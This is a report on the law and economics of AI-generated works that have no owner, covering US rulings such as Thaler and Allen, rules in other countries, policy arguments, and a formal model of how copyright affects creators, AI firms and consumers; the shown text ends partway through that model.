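# What happens to markets, AI companies and human creators when AI output cannot be owned

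## Which AI outputs can nobody own?

Copyright gives the author of a book, a picture, a song or a computer program control over who may copy and sell it. In the United States and many other countries, only human authors get that control. When a generative AI system produces text, images, music or code and no person contributes enough of the expression, the result has no owner, and anyone may copy, sell or adapt it. In this report, "unprotected AI output" means such material, and "AI-copyrightability" means how much protection a country's law gives AI-generated works compared with human-made ones.

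When nobody owns an AI-generated picture, a publisher cannot use copyright to stop a rival from reselling it, and illustrators have to compete with pictures that anyone can use without a licence. The size of these financial effects depends on how much AI output has no owner, which is less than people often suppose.

### What copyright grants, and at what price

Copyright arises automatically when someone puts a work into lasting form. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the leading American ruling on machine authorship, from the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the basic terms. Protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If an employee creates the work, the employer counts as the author, and the term is 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner. American authors own the copyright without registering, but they generally have to register with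 the U.S. Copyright Office before they can sue a copier. Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds, and not ideas or facts. Anyone may paint an elephant at sunset, but copying someone else's painting of one may infringe copyright.

The public domain is the material nobody owns, including works whose copyright has expired and material that copyright law never covered. Unprotected AI output enters it as soon as it is generated, whereas a novel usually enters it decades after the author's death. The output's maker can still keep the file secret or bind customers by contract, but a stranger who finds a copy doesn't need the maker's permission, or have to pay the maker, under copyright law.

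The usual economic argument for copyright is that it lets authors recover the fixed cost of creating a work. A novel may take two years to write but only a second to copy. If copiers can sell it from the first day, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of one more copy, and the author, who alone bore the cost of writing, never earns it back. An author who foresees this may not write the book. The D.C. Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, says copyright exists "to encourage the production of works that others might reproduce more cheaply".

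Copyright also has a drawback. Suppose an e-book costs practically nothing to copy and sells for ten dollars. A reader who would have paid only four dollars goes without it. She misses out on four dollars' worth of enjoyment, and the publisher gains nothing in return. Economists use the term deadweight loss for the value lost when a price above the cost of copying keeps out people who would have gained from a work. Under copyright, the public accepts this loss on existing works in order to get new ones that would not otherwise be made.

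AI upsets one side of that trade. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a study of who can own AI output, drew on more than 10,000 public comments, several of which addressed this point. The legal scholar Xiyin Tang and co-signatories argued that generating a work costs next to nothing, so its producer can compete with imitators without legal help. Others added that machines need no incentive. Supporters of protection replied that it would encourage people to make more works with AI, which would benefit the public. The Office sided with the opponents of protection and found no case for new rights.

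These are opinions, and nobody in the exchange measured anything. The claim about near-zero cost fits a picture made from a single prompt much better than one that took weeks of prompting and retouching, and it leaves out the cost of building the model.

### A machine cannot be an author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the work autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, so Thaler sued. In 2023 a federal district court in Washington ruled against him, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The appeals court also ruled against him on 18 March 2025.

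The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the D.C. Circuit inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. Under the Act, an author can own property, has a lifespan that determines how long copyright lasts, may leave a widow or children who inherit certain rights, signs transfers, and forms intentions about joint works. None of this makes sense for a machine, and wherever the Act mentions machines, they are tools that people use. The court conceded that no single item on this list settles the question, since childless people write books and nineteenth-century married women were authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. It relied on the list as a whole and on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human origin since 1973, three years before Congress passed the present Act.

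The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so they left open whether Congress could change the rule by statute. They also declined to consider Thaler's fallback claim, that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument at the agency stage. The ruling therefore covers only works that applicants themselves say have no human author, and few people who sell AI images have reason to describe them that way.

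The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026, as Reuters reported in *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent. It leaves the appeals ruling in place without deciding the question itself, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026).

### What a person has to add

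Cases in which a person played some part in making the output are harder and far more common. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the result. The Office compared prompting to commissioning a work. Courts have long held that a customer who tells a sculptor or a programmer what to make contributes ideas, and that the author is the person who turns those ideas into finished form.

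The Office also tested prompting itself, using Google's Gemini. Its long prompt asked for a professional photo of a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy weather, and included instructions about lens, light and focus. The picture had the spectacles and the pipe but lacked the detailed wood requested. The system filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

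The Copyright Office also has a broader argument than the single cat example, which is weak evidence for a general rule. If the same prompt can produce many different pictures, something other than the prompt determines how each one looks. The Office says that repeatedly revising the prompt doesn't help, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

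The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, telling the Office that a person should count as the author when their prompt is detailed enough to carry their original conception into the output. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps working on a canvas until it matches the picture in her head. Another law professor, Daniel Gervais, argued against this view by saying that a shopper who goes into a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it. His analogy fits a user who types one line and picks from four results, but it is weaker for one who writes three paragraphs specifying the composition, the light and the pose, because galleries don't stock pictures that match such detailed descriptions.

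The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that its conclusion depends on how AI tools work. It says the answer may change if prompts come to control the expression, and that the case for protection gets weaker if systems automatically rewrite users' prompts, as some already did. So the range of unprotected AI output can change without any change to the statute.

Copyright is more likely to protect other kinds of human work than prompting. *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, combines human-written text with pictures from Midjourney, an image generator. Managing IP's *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* reports that the Office registered the book in September 2022 and moved to cancel the registration the following month. In February 2023 the Office decided that copyright covers the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual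 Midjourney images. Other people may therefore print a single generated picture on a poster, but they may not reprint the book.

Kashtanova later fed a hand-made drawing of a masked face with roses into an AI system, which produced a realistic, three-dimensional version. The Office registered that work too, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible. It refused to register an image that combined the applicant's own photograph with the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photograph was not clearly enough visible in the result. Creative edits to an AI image can be protected. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is still protected as a film, though the backgrounds on their own are not.

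Some work made with AI can still be owned. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the human-author rule does not bar protection for work that people make with AI's help. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts that the rule will have little practical effect for that reason. By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it put the number of registered works made using AI in the thousands. That is small compared with the roughly half a million applications it receives each year, but copyright does not depend on registration, so the count is a poor measure of how much AI-assisted work has an owner.

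### The case of the 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, pending before a federal district court in Colorado, tests whether prompting an AI can earn a person copyright in the result. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which took first place at the Colorado State Fair. The fullest account of how he made it is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is one side's brief but draws on what Allen told the agency for these details. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, from which he could pick one and ask for variations. He then retouched his final choice in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

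The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. He argues, according to the court coverage listed in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, that an image generator is like a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait against the objection that a machine had made it, citing the photographer's choices of pose, costume and arrangement. The Office responds that in Midjourney most choices of that kind come from the training data and from the random noise in which every image starts.

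Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026. On 28 May 2026 Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still described the case as pending. A win for Allen would be the first American ruling to take heavily prompted images out of the public domain, though a district court's decision does not bind other courts. A loss might not settle whether such images can be copyrighted. The Office argues that the judge should defer to its findings of fact, so he could rule merely that its refusal was reasonable on this record.

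Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because the prize had made the picture famous. An image doesn't reliably show how much a person contributed to it. Someone who finds one online usually can't tell whether it is free to copy, and a cautious business will probably treat it as owned. Some material that anyone could legally copy may go uncopied for that reason alone.

### The same picture in Beijing, London and Seoul

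Elsewhere, courts and governments mostly agree that copyright needs a human author, but they differ on which AI outputs meet that requirement. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion had copyright, and that the user who made it was its author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the judgment, the user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, which the court considered an intellectual achievement that expressed his personality. In 2025 a court in Changshu, in eastern China, also protected an image made with prompts.

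The Beijing judges counted the user's choices and adjustments as authorship, while the US Copyright Office regards the same activity as supplying ideas to someone or something else. That disagreement explains the contrast with Allen better than the number of prompts does, since he used several times as many. Chinese judgments of this kind do not bind later courts, so the Beijing ruling suggests where the law may be heading but does not settle it.

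South Korea's position is close to that of the United States. In 2023, its culture ministry and copyright commission issued guidance that rules out registration where no human contributed creatively to the form of the expression. If someone edits AI output, only the edited part is protected, and a creative arrangement can qualify as a compilation. On that basis, the Korean authorities reportedly registered an AI-generated film in December 2023 for its human editing. Japan's guidelines of May 2024 leave more room for protection, because the factors that decide each case include the content of the prompts and the number of attempts.

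Britain is an exception because a 1988 statute protects works that a computer generates with no human author. The statute treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation as its author, and protection lasts 50 years from the making of the work. Read literally, the rule could give even a picture like Thaler's an owner. But as of 2022 no court had applied it to AI, and it is unclear whether the person who made the arrangements would be the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the model. The British government consulted on the rule in 2021 and kept it, saying it could not tell whether repeal would help or hurt innovation. It reopened the question in a new consultation in December 2024. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions, and it is also unclear how those apply to AI.

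The same file can therefore have an owner in one country and none in another. For someone who sells AI images online, copyright protection depends on where the copier is.

### Three disputes that people run together

Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. Such lawsuits can concern quite different issues. One is who owns the output, which determines whether the person who generated a picture can stop others from copying it.

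Whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission is a separate question. The photo agency Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its photographs for training, and in April 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Even a complete victory for Getty would not give anyone copyright in the pictures Stability's models generate.

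A third kind of dispute is over whether an output copies somebody else's work. Mondaq's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* reports on a case over an AI-made image shown at a Tesla event. A federal court rejected the defence that an image from the film *Blade Runner 2049* had served only as a step towards a new and different picture. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to imitate his art on book covers, because he had not shown substantial similarity. A company that uses prompts to make a near copy of a film gets no copyright in the result, and may also owe the film's owner damages.

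## What do economists predict if AI output stays unowned?

The effect of leaving a work unowned depends partly on what it cost to make. Suppose 10,000 readers value a story at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10, and extra copies cost nothing to make. A copyright owner earns the most by charging $5. Half the readers buy it, for $25,000 in revenue. The other 5,000 go without a story they value at $2.50 on average, so the deadweight loss is $12,500.

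If the story cost $20,000 to write, that loss is worth accepting. The writer makes a $5,000 profit, and the buyers value the story at $12,500 more than they pay for it. Without protection she could not recover the $20,000, so she would not write the story, and none of the 10,000 readers could read it.

If an AI system can produce an equally good story for $2, each of the roughly 8,000 readers who value it at more than that has reason to generate it. If one of them posts it online, everyone can read it. Copyright would not increase the supply of stories in this case, but a $5 price would still shut out 5,000 people.

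But the owner probably couldn't charge $5, because copyright stops people from copying a story but not from prompting a system for a similar one. If that costs $2, nobody will pay the owner more than $2. At that price only 2,000 readers go without, and they lose $1 each on average, or $2,000 in all. Cheap generation therefore reduces both the harm and the good that copyright does.

These calculations depend on three assumptions: the $2 story is as good as the $20,000 one, $2 covers everything needed to get it to readers, and someone has already paid to build the model. People who disagree about whether to protect AI output mostly disagree about one of these assumptions.

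### The case against protection

Patrick Goold, an academic at City University of London, more or less accepts all three in *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works* (2025). He holds that a state should grant copyright only if the benefits exceed the costs and no other policy does the job better. He thinks the costs are certain, and gives the example of a fake picture of Pope Francis that went viral in 2023, which he enjoyed for free. If somebody had owned it, he says, he would not have bothered to find the owner and pay for a licence, so he would have missed out on enjoying it.

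He doubts the benefits because production is so easy. He had never painted anything, yet he had already made hundreds of images with Midjourney, and putting them online costs practically nothing. He expects no shortage without copyright and, if anything, fears that people will generate so much that human creators go out of business.

Goold doesn't know whether the costs outweigh the benefits, but he would bet against protection. The Pope picture suits his case well because people make pictures like it for fun. His example of a work that does need copyright is the film *Wicked*, which had a budget of $145 million. Many works fall between these two examples, and he doesn't say whether a carefully made AI film would need copyright.

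The British government has reached a similar view and proposes to abolish its 1988 copyright protection for computer-generated works. Lord Young, the minister responsible for the rule, said it was meant to let people invest in AI "with confidence". The government's March 2026 *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* questioned whether that reasoning still holds, now that machines produce text and pictures in bulk at very low cost. The government also found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. OpenAI told the consultation that abolition would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in what its models generate.

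The government also points out that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without having such a rule. This is weak evidence because the three countries differ in many other ways, and Chinese courts have protected some images generated from prompts anyway. A developer in California can also sell to British users without moving, so the British rule could raise demand for AI tools everywhere without bringing any laboratories to Britain.

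The consultation responses are also inconclusive. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions on the rule opposed keeping it, but a large share of the answers came from the creative industries. When the government asked how abolition would affect respondents' own organisations, only 34% replied, and 41% of those expected some harm. Their most common complaint was that abolition would cause confusion, not that they would make less.

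### Would ownership draw money into AI?

Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who brought Stephen Thaler's case over a machine-made picture, argued in IPWatchdog's *We Need a Copyright Reboot for Robots* (2023) that refusing to protect AI output "would be a major disincentive to the use and development of AI". He predicted that music and film studios would use generative systems in place of human creatives, to the public's benefit. Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman have made the economic case at greater length. As Goold reports it, they expect ownership to encourage people to generate and distribute valuable works, and to encourage companies to build and improve systems such as the image generator DALL-E 2. They consider copyright a poor tool for helping artists who lose their jobs to automation, and Goold agrees.

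In his petition to the Supreme Court, Thaler accused the Copyright Office of creating a "chilling effect" and warned of irreversible damage to AI development during "critically important years", according to *No Human, No Copyright*. The law firm Duane Morris reports that supporters of the petition also argued that unclear rules on how much human authorship is enough deter investment and put small businesses at a disadvantage. A group of professors including Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig told the Court that excluding AI-created works from copyright threatens American economic growth, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). The Court declined to hear the case, so the rule remains in force and these predictions can be tested.

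De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) make a more careful version of the investment argument in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*. They accept that the cheaper it is to create something, the weaker the case for rewarding its creation. But building the model is expensive. If its output is hard to sell because anyone may copy it, the model is worth less to its customers, and its developer earns less. The incentive problem then shifts from the writer of the story to the developer of the model.

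For example, a greeting-card company might pay $500 a month for a system that writes verses if it alone could print them. If every rival were free to reprint them the following week, it would pay less, perhaps a lot less.

The economists describe a way around this. A developer can offer a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, and charge customers for access through an app or a paid interface, whatever the legal status of the output. OpenAI's answer to the British government fits that kind of business. The developer could still lose something, because the card company decides how much access is worth.

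Goold replies instead that patents already exist to encourage invention. Nobody grants copyright in typed pages to encourage the invention of typewriters, or gives Microsoft the copyright in documents that people write in Word. The inventor of a new kind of typewriter can get a 20-year patent. If Google can't stop OpenAI from using its technology, it has less reason to invest in it, and copyright in AI-generated pictures won't fix that. Goold argues that where copyright in output did add to the incentive, the public would have to put up with two monopolies to achieve one aim, and the two might interact badly.

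The typewriter comparison is imperfect because owning their novels gives novelists more reason to buy typewriters, even if legislatures never intended that effect. The size of the effect depends on how many customers want to sell what the machine helps them make. A student who wants an explanation of photosynthesis or an office worker who wants a meeting summary doesn't care who owns the text, but a record label probably does. Goold's argument depends on buyers like the label making up a small share of AI demand, and he gives no figure for that share.

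Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $12.75 billion in 2015 to $91.9 billion in 2022, according to Statista data in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, 2024). Most countries gave no copyright to machine-made works in those years, so AI investment can grow quickly without it. This counts against the strongest warnings that investment will suffer if AI output stays unowned. But these totals can't settle the question, because most of the money had little to do with selling generated pictures or songs, and nobody can observe how much companies would have invested under another rule.

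### The costs that AI does not remove

Generating a story is only part of the cost of publishing it. Suppose a small publisher spends $12,000 to publish one AI-generated story. It spends $1,000 generating 500 stories at $2 each, $6,000 on an editor to read them and pick the best, $1,000 on checking the chosen story for errors and passages from other people's books, and $4,000 on advertising.

With copyright and a $5 price, the publisher earns $25,000 and makes a healthy profit. Without copyright, a rival can copy the advertised story on the first day and pay for none of the reading, checking or advertising. If half the stories fail, the publisher spends $24,000 for each success, while the copier waits to see what sells and copies only that.

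So the argument from cheap production holds for the Pope picture but not for this publisher, unless the publisher can recover its costs another way. A head start of a few weeks could be enough, or readers might do the sorting for free through ratings. Cuntz and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization and the Swiss intellectual property office, note that fashion houses make much of their money by being first, and that makers of AI works might earn from advertising or live performance.

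In discussing inventions, they point out that lawyers ask whether AI reduces the human contribution so far that the result no longer qualifies for protection, while economists ask whether it reduces the total resources that the work takes. This distinction is missing from much of the legal debate. The answers can differ because a film might contain almost nothing that a human wrote or drew and still cost a great deal in computing, selection and promotion.

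De Rassenfosse and colleagues put most weight on costs that arise after the creative act. Some people write novels they never publish, and they don't need copyright to do it. Filming a script, however, requires someone to risk a lot of money. The finished film would have its own copyright, but if a machine wrote the script, a rival could film it too. Ownership also helps strangers trade. A person with a good script but no camera has to show it to a studio, and if nobody owns the script, the studio can use it without paying her. The economists warn that such markets could unravel.

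They conclude that a blanket refusal to protect AI output is "extremely unlikely" to benefit society. Part of their reasoning is odd, because they point out that creative machines make useful works at low marginal cost, which is why Goold thinks protection is pointless. Their points about filming and trading scripts support the conclusion much better, as does their observation that people will adapt to a ban on protection. Some will use AI in clumsier ways than they need to, just so they can claim a human author. Others will hide that they used it, which would leave policymakers knowing less about how people use the technology.

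How much a ban affects the publisher depends on which of its costs produce something it can own. If the editor rewrites half the story, copyright covers the rewriting. If she instead reads 500 stories and picks the best one unchanged, the $6,000 spent on her judgment probably produces nothing the publisher can own under the American rules, and the money spent on advertising certainly doesn't. The law therefore protects only some of the spending that is still needed when AI writes the story, regardless of who most needs to recover their costs.

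Several proposals try to redraw that line. The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE, a research centre that generally favours strong property rights, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that it saw no reason to protect purely automatic output. It wanted protection whenever a person makes a "nontrivial contribution", and it counted writing the prompt, steering successive versions and deciding that the result is good enough as authorship. That would give our editor her copyright, and a good many casual users theirs too. (The centre later urged the British government to focus on outputs, which sounds like a call to protect them. It meant that authors should be able to challenge AI output that resembles their own work too closely.)

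*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) favours the Copyright Office's narrower approach of protecting only the human part of a work. It argues that broader protection could let a small human contribution turn a large amount of free material into private property. This objection is strong when the contribution is as minor as a changed comma, but it doesn't help a publisher whose main expense was selecting the material.

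British law already protects the money spent on a sound recording or film by giving its producer a separate copyright, whether or not anyone made creative choices. According to the UK government, this covers recordings and films that an AI system generates. Abolishing the 1988 rule would leave that right in place. Some respondents to the consultation suggested a similar right for AI text and images, lasting between two and ten years instead of the present 50. The story's publisher would then have time to recover the $12,000 before anyone could use the story freely, but the Pope picture would get the same term without justification.

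### What nobody has measured

Copyright affects whether a work gets made only when its fixed cost is more than its maker could earn without copyright but less than she could earn with it. She would make a less expensive work anyway, and wouldn't make a more expensive one even with copyright. The dispute is therefore about how many AI works have fixed costs in that range.

As a rough example, suppose some stories cost $2 to make and others cost $12,000, only the expensive ones need copyright to get made, and owners of either kind can charge $5. Copyright then adds $25,500 of value after costs for each expensive story it brings into existence, and loses $12,500 for each cheap story that would have existed anyway. It adds value overall if more than about a third of the stories are expensive. The threshold changes with prices and costs, but there is always one, and nobody knows which side of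 it the market is on.

*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, edited by Lutes (2025), contains the fullest discussion of what researchers would have to find out. The U.S. Copyright Office commissioned the volume from ten economists but did not endorse their ideas. Imke Reimers led the chapter on protecting AI output with Joel Waldfogel, who also co-wrote the paper describing a blanket ban as extremely unlikely to help. They assume for the sake of argument that courts can tell AI works from human ones, but they call that an open question.

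These economists start from the idea that an AI work may displace a human one, so its social value can be smaller than its value to the people who enjoy it. A singer who can't afford a songwriter may use an AI song to make a record that would not otherwise exist, and the public gains a record. Another singer, who would have hired a songwriter, may use the same system to save the fee. The public then gets one song in place of another, and a songwriter loses income.

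The losses could go beyond individual sales. Musicians who try many variations on a style occasionally start a new genre. Citing a model by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, Reimers and Waldfogel worry that cheap, formulaic AI works could crowd out such experiments. Fewer human works would also leave less new material for training later models. But Reimers and Waldfogel also take seriously the possibility that, if the daring part of a work is the idea, AI could encourage experiments by letting people try more ideas, faster.

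If AI works destroy more value than they add, there is no reason to encourage more of them with copyright. If they add value overall, Reimers and Waldfogel say, the case for copyright is still incomplete, because enough of them might appear without it. Protection makes sense only if the extra works, adjusted for quality, are worth more than the access the public gives up. They call it a "largely unstudied question" whether AI works still have a fixed-cost problem big enough to justify that loss of access. A year later, *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) still described economic theory on generative AI and intellectual property as limited.

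Hits are hard to predict, and the screenwriter William Goldman summed up the film business as "nobody knows anything". Cheaper production therefore adds some hits along with many duds. If publishers could tell in advance which works would succeed, they would already have made the good ones, and lower costs would add only works that were barely worth making before. The extra hits strengthen the case for letting people generate freely, but the extra duds raise the cost of finding those hits, which was the publisher's main expense.

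### Who keeps hiring people?

Human creators would still have to compete with AI output if it had no copyright, although many respondents to the British consultation expected otherwise. A picture stays on the market when nobody owns it, and an illustrator may find it harder to compete with a free picture than with one that has a licence fee.

The lack of ownership could still protect some jobs indirectly. Cuntz and colleagues predict that producers of expensive works, such as blockbuster films, may avoid AI because they can't own the result, and so keep hiring writers, actors and musicians. These producers would miss out on cheaper production and new forms of expression. The people they hire would also be somewhat less secure than before, because a studio can threaten during pay negotiations to replace them with AI, even if it never does. The prediction applies only to clients who need ownership.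 A café that wants a picture for this week's menu, for example, has little reason to care if another café copies it.

Creators also use AI, which could raise or lower their earnings. Suppose illustrators need 10 hours per picture and clients order 100 pictures a year, or 1,000 hours of work. If AI cuts the time to five hours, illustrators will work more hours only if clients order more than 200 pictures a year. That depends on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond, and Reimers and Waldfogel leave the outcome open. The camera, they note, put many portrait painters out of business and later made cinema possible, which benefited the public but did little for those painters.

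De Rassenfosse and colleagues raise the bleaker possibility that creative content becomes a commodity, as paper did after the Fourdrinier machine mechanised papermaking in the early 19th century. They still expect some works to keep an exceptionally high value. If they are right, average earnings could hide a widening gap between a few successful creators and everyone else.

Most of these authors hedge their predictions, and several of them can be true at once. The table lists each prediction in a form that evidence could contradict.

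| Outcome | Prediction if AI output stays unowned | Whose argument | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | People make about as many cheap works, such as single images, as they would with copyright. | Goold | Output of cheap works rises clearly where a country grants protection. |
| Supply | Producers of expensive works avoid AI for the parts they want to own. | Cuntz and colleagues | Big studios use AI for those parts as freely as makers of cheap content do. |
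| Price | Copies of an unowned work sell for little more than the cost of copying. | Lutes | Unowned works sell for as much as similar works with an owner. |
| Price | A growing supply of AI output pushes down the price of routine content. | De Rassenfosse and colleagues | Prices for routine text and images hold steady as AI supply grows. |
| AI investment | Companies invest less in building and using AI than they would with copyright. | Abbott and Rothman, as Goold reports them | Investment doesn't respond when countries grant or remove protection. |
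| AI investment | Developers of hosted models can still recover their costs by charging for access. | De Rassenfosse and colleagues | Customers refuse to pay enough for access because they can't own the output. |
| Human income | Human creators lose work to AI even though nobody owns its output. | Goold | Earnings in trades exposed to AI keep pace with earnings in similar trades that are not. |
| Human income | Clients who need to own what they commission cut their hiring less than other clients do. | Cuntz and colleagues | Both groups cut their hiring equally. |
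| Human income | Creators who use AI earn more in fields where lower prices bring in many new buyers. | Reimers and Waldfogel | Sales multiply in those fields and creators' earnings still fall. |

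## What does a formal model say about creators, AI companies and consumers?

The predictions in that table treat creators, AI companies and consumers separately, but each group's choices affect the others. If copyright in AI pictures draws illustrators to image generators, fewer of them draw by hand, and developers have fewer new drawings to train on. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) puts these choices into a single set of equations. Yang studies operations at London Business School, and Zhang teaches law at the University of Southern California. The version described below, revised in December 2025, lets the AI company set its own price.

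### Who decides what

A regulator first makes two choices. One is AI-copyrightability, written φ (phi), which here means the share of a human work's earnings that an AI work of the same quality can earn. At φ = 1 the law treats the two alike, and at φ = 0.5 the AI work earns half as much. φ stays above zero because people can earn something from unprotected work, for instance by selling it straight to a publisher.

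The regulator also chooses f, the amount an AI company has to pay for each work it trains on. Setting f to zero corresponds to treating training as fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission or payment.

There are two periods, and in each one every creator decides whether to make something by hand, make it with AI, or make nothing. A creator's skill, x, lies between 0 and 1, with creators spread evenly along the scale. It is the chance that something she makes by hand turns out well. A good work is worth 1 to consumers and a bad one is worth nothing. With full copyright she keeps a share β (beta) of that value, and working by hand costs her cH, so on average she earns:

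βx − cH

If she uses AI, she earns:

φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p

The part in square brackets is the chance that the AI work turns out well. It combines the AI model's quality, X, with her skill, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the AI model. Her own costs, cA, are lower than when she works by hand, but she also pays the AI company a fee, p.

An extra unit of skill adds β to what a creator earns working by hand, but only φβ(1 − λ) to what she earns using AI. The most skilled people therefore work by hand, those in the middle use AI and the least skilled create nothing, though any of these groups can be empty.

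Between the periods, the AI company gathers human-made works, trains a better AI model and sets a new fee. Yang and Zhang assume competition is strong enough to force the company to offer creators the best mix of quality and price that lets it break even. In the first period it has no costs to cover, so the fee is zero.

### Three levels of protection

Suppose β = 0.6, cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05, λ = 0.6, X = 0.5 and p = 0. Yang and Zhang use similar values in their charts, but these are illustrative, not estimated from any real market. I calculated the results below from their equations.

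An illustrator with a skill of 0.9 earns 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.24, by hand. At φ = 1 she switches to AI, which lowers her chance of making a good picture to 66% but saves her so much work that she earns about 0.35. At φ = 0.5 she would earn only 0.15 with AI, so she goes back to drawing by hand.

A beginner with a skill of 0.2 would lose money making pictures by hand. With AI, he has a 38% chance of making a good picture, and he earns 0.18 at φ = 1 and 0.06 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.2 he would make a tiny loss, so he stops making pictures.

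| | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 0% | 29% | 48% |
| Creators who use AI | 100% | 71% | 23% |
| Creators who make nothing | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Expected good works per creator | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Consumers' gain | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Creators' income after costs | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Consumers and creators together | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

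The output of good work is highest at an intermediate level of protection for AI output (φ). Suppose the AI model has a quality of 0.5, so that people with skill above 0.5 do better work by hand and those below it do better work with AI. Full protection leads too many skilled people to use AI, while weak protection leaves too many beginners making nothing. In this example, output is highest when φ is about 0.28, the lowest level at which every beginner still takes part. Consumers also do best at that level.

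The combined gain is highest when φ is about 0.75, because it counts the time and effort that AI saves creators as well as the quality of what they make. It is almost as high when φ is 1.

The row on creators' income rises with φ because it includes everyone who uses an image generator, even beginners. Our illustrator's income from handmade work doesn't depend on φ or on how many AI pictures other people make, because a good work is worth 1 to consumers however many there are. Displacement, where buyers choose AI output over a human's work, can't happen in these equations. Yang and Zhang conclude that stronger protection raises the total income of all creators, but their model leaves out the competition that working illustrators worry about most.

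Nobody has measured φ for a real market either. Yang and Zhang cite a fall of about 32% in freelance prices for AI art after an American court ruling, but that figure doesn't measure how much an AI picture earns compared with an equally good human one.

### When there is plenty to train on

Yang and Zhang first suppose that developers have a practically unlimited stock of works they haven't yet used. They think video generation is in roughly this position. If training is free, the company improves its AI model to the maximum, X = 1, and still charges nothing.

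Making the company pay for training would then do no good, because it would mostly be buying old works. The payments would raise its fee without giving creators much reason to make new works. Yang and Zhang prove that free training leads to the best AI models, the highest creator income in the second period and the largest total gain. Consumers are also better off in the cases Yang and Zhang calculated.

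Stronger protection for AI output raises creators' total income in both periods. If training isn't free, it also tends to improve the AI model. Creators who can earn more from AI output will pay more for the tool that makes it, so the company can afford more training data. This is the investment argument from the previous section, which the presiding judge in the Beijing case also made in an interview.

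Consumers have less to gain. A higher φ gives creators a bigger share of each AI work's value and draws some skilled people away from better handmade work, although it also brings in beginners. Yang and Zhang find that if the AI model is good enough to start with, free training and full copyright for AI output together maximise both creators' income and the total gain. This result is the most favourable to supporters of protection, but it depends on the supply of training data never running out.

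### When new human work runs short

In the opposite case, developers have already used up the existing works and can train only on what people make without AI in the first period. Yang and Zhang think text models are closer to this position. Stronger protection still raises demand for AI tools, but here it also reduces the supply of human work to train on.

In their numerical examples, training on an amount Q of good human work raises the quality of the AI model from X₁ to:

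X₂ = 1 − (1 − X₁)e^(−kQ)

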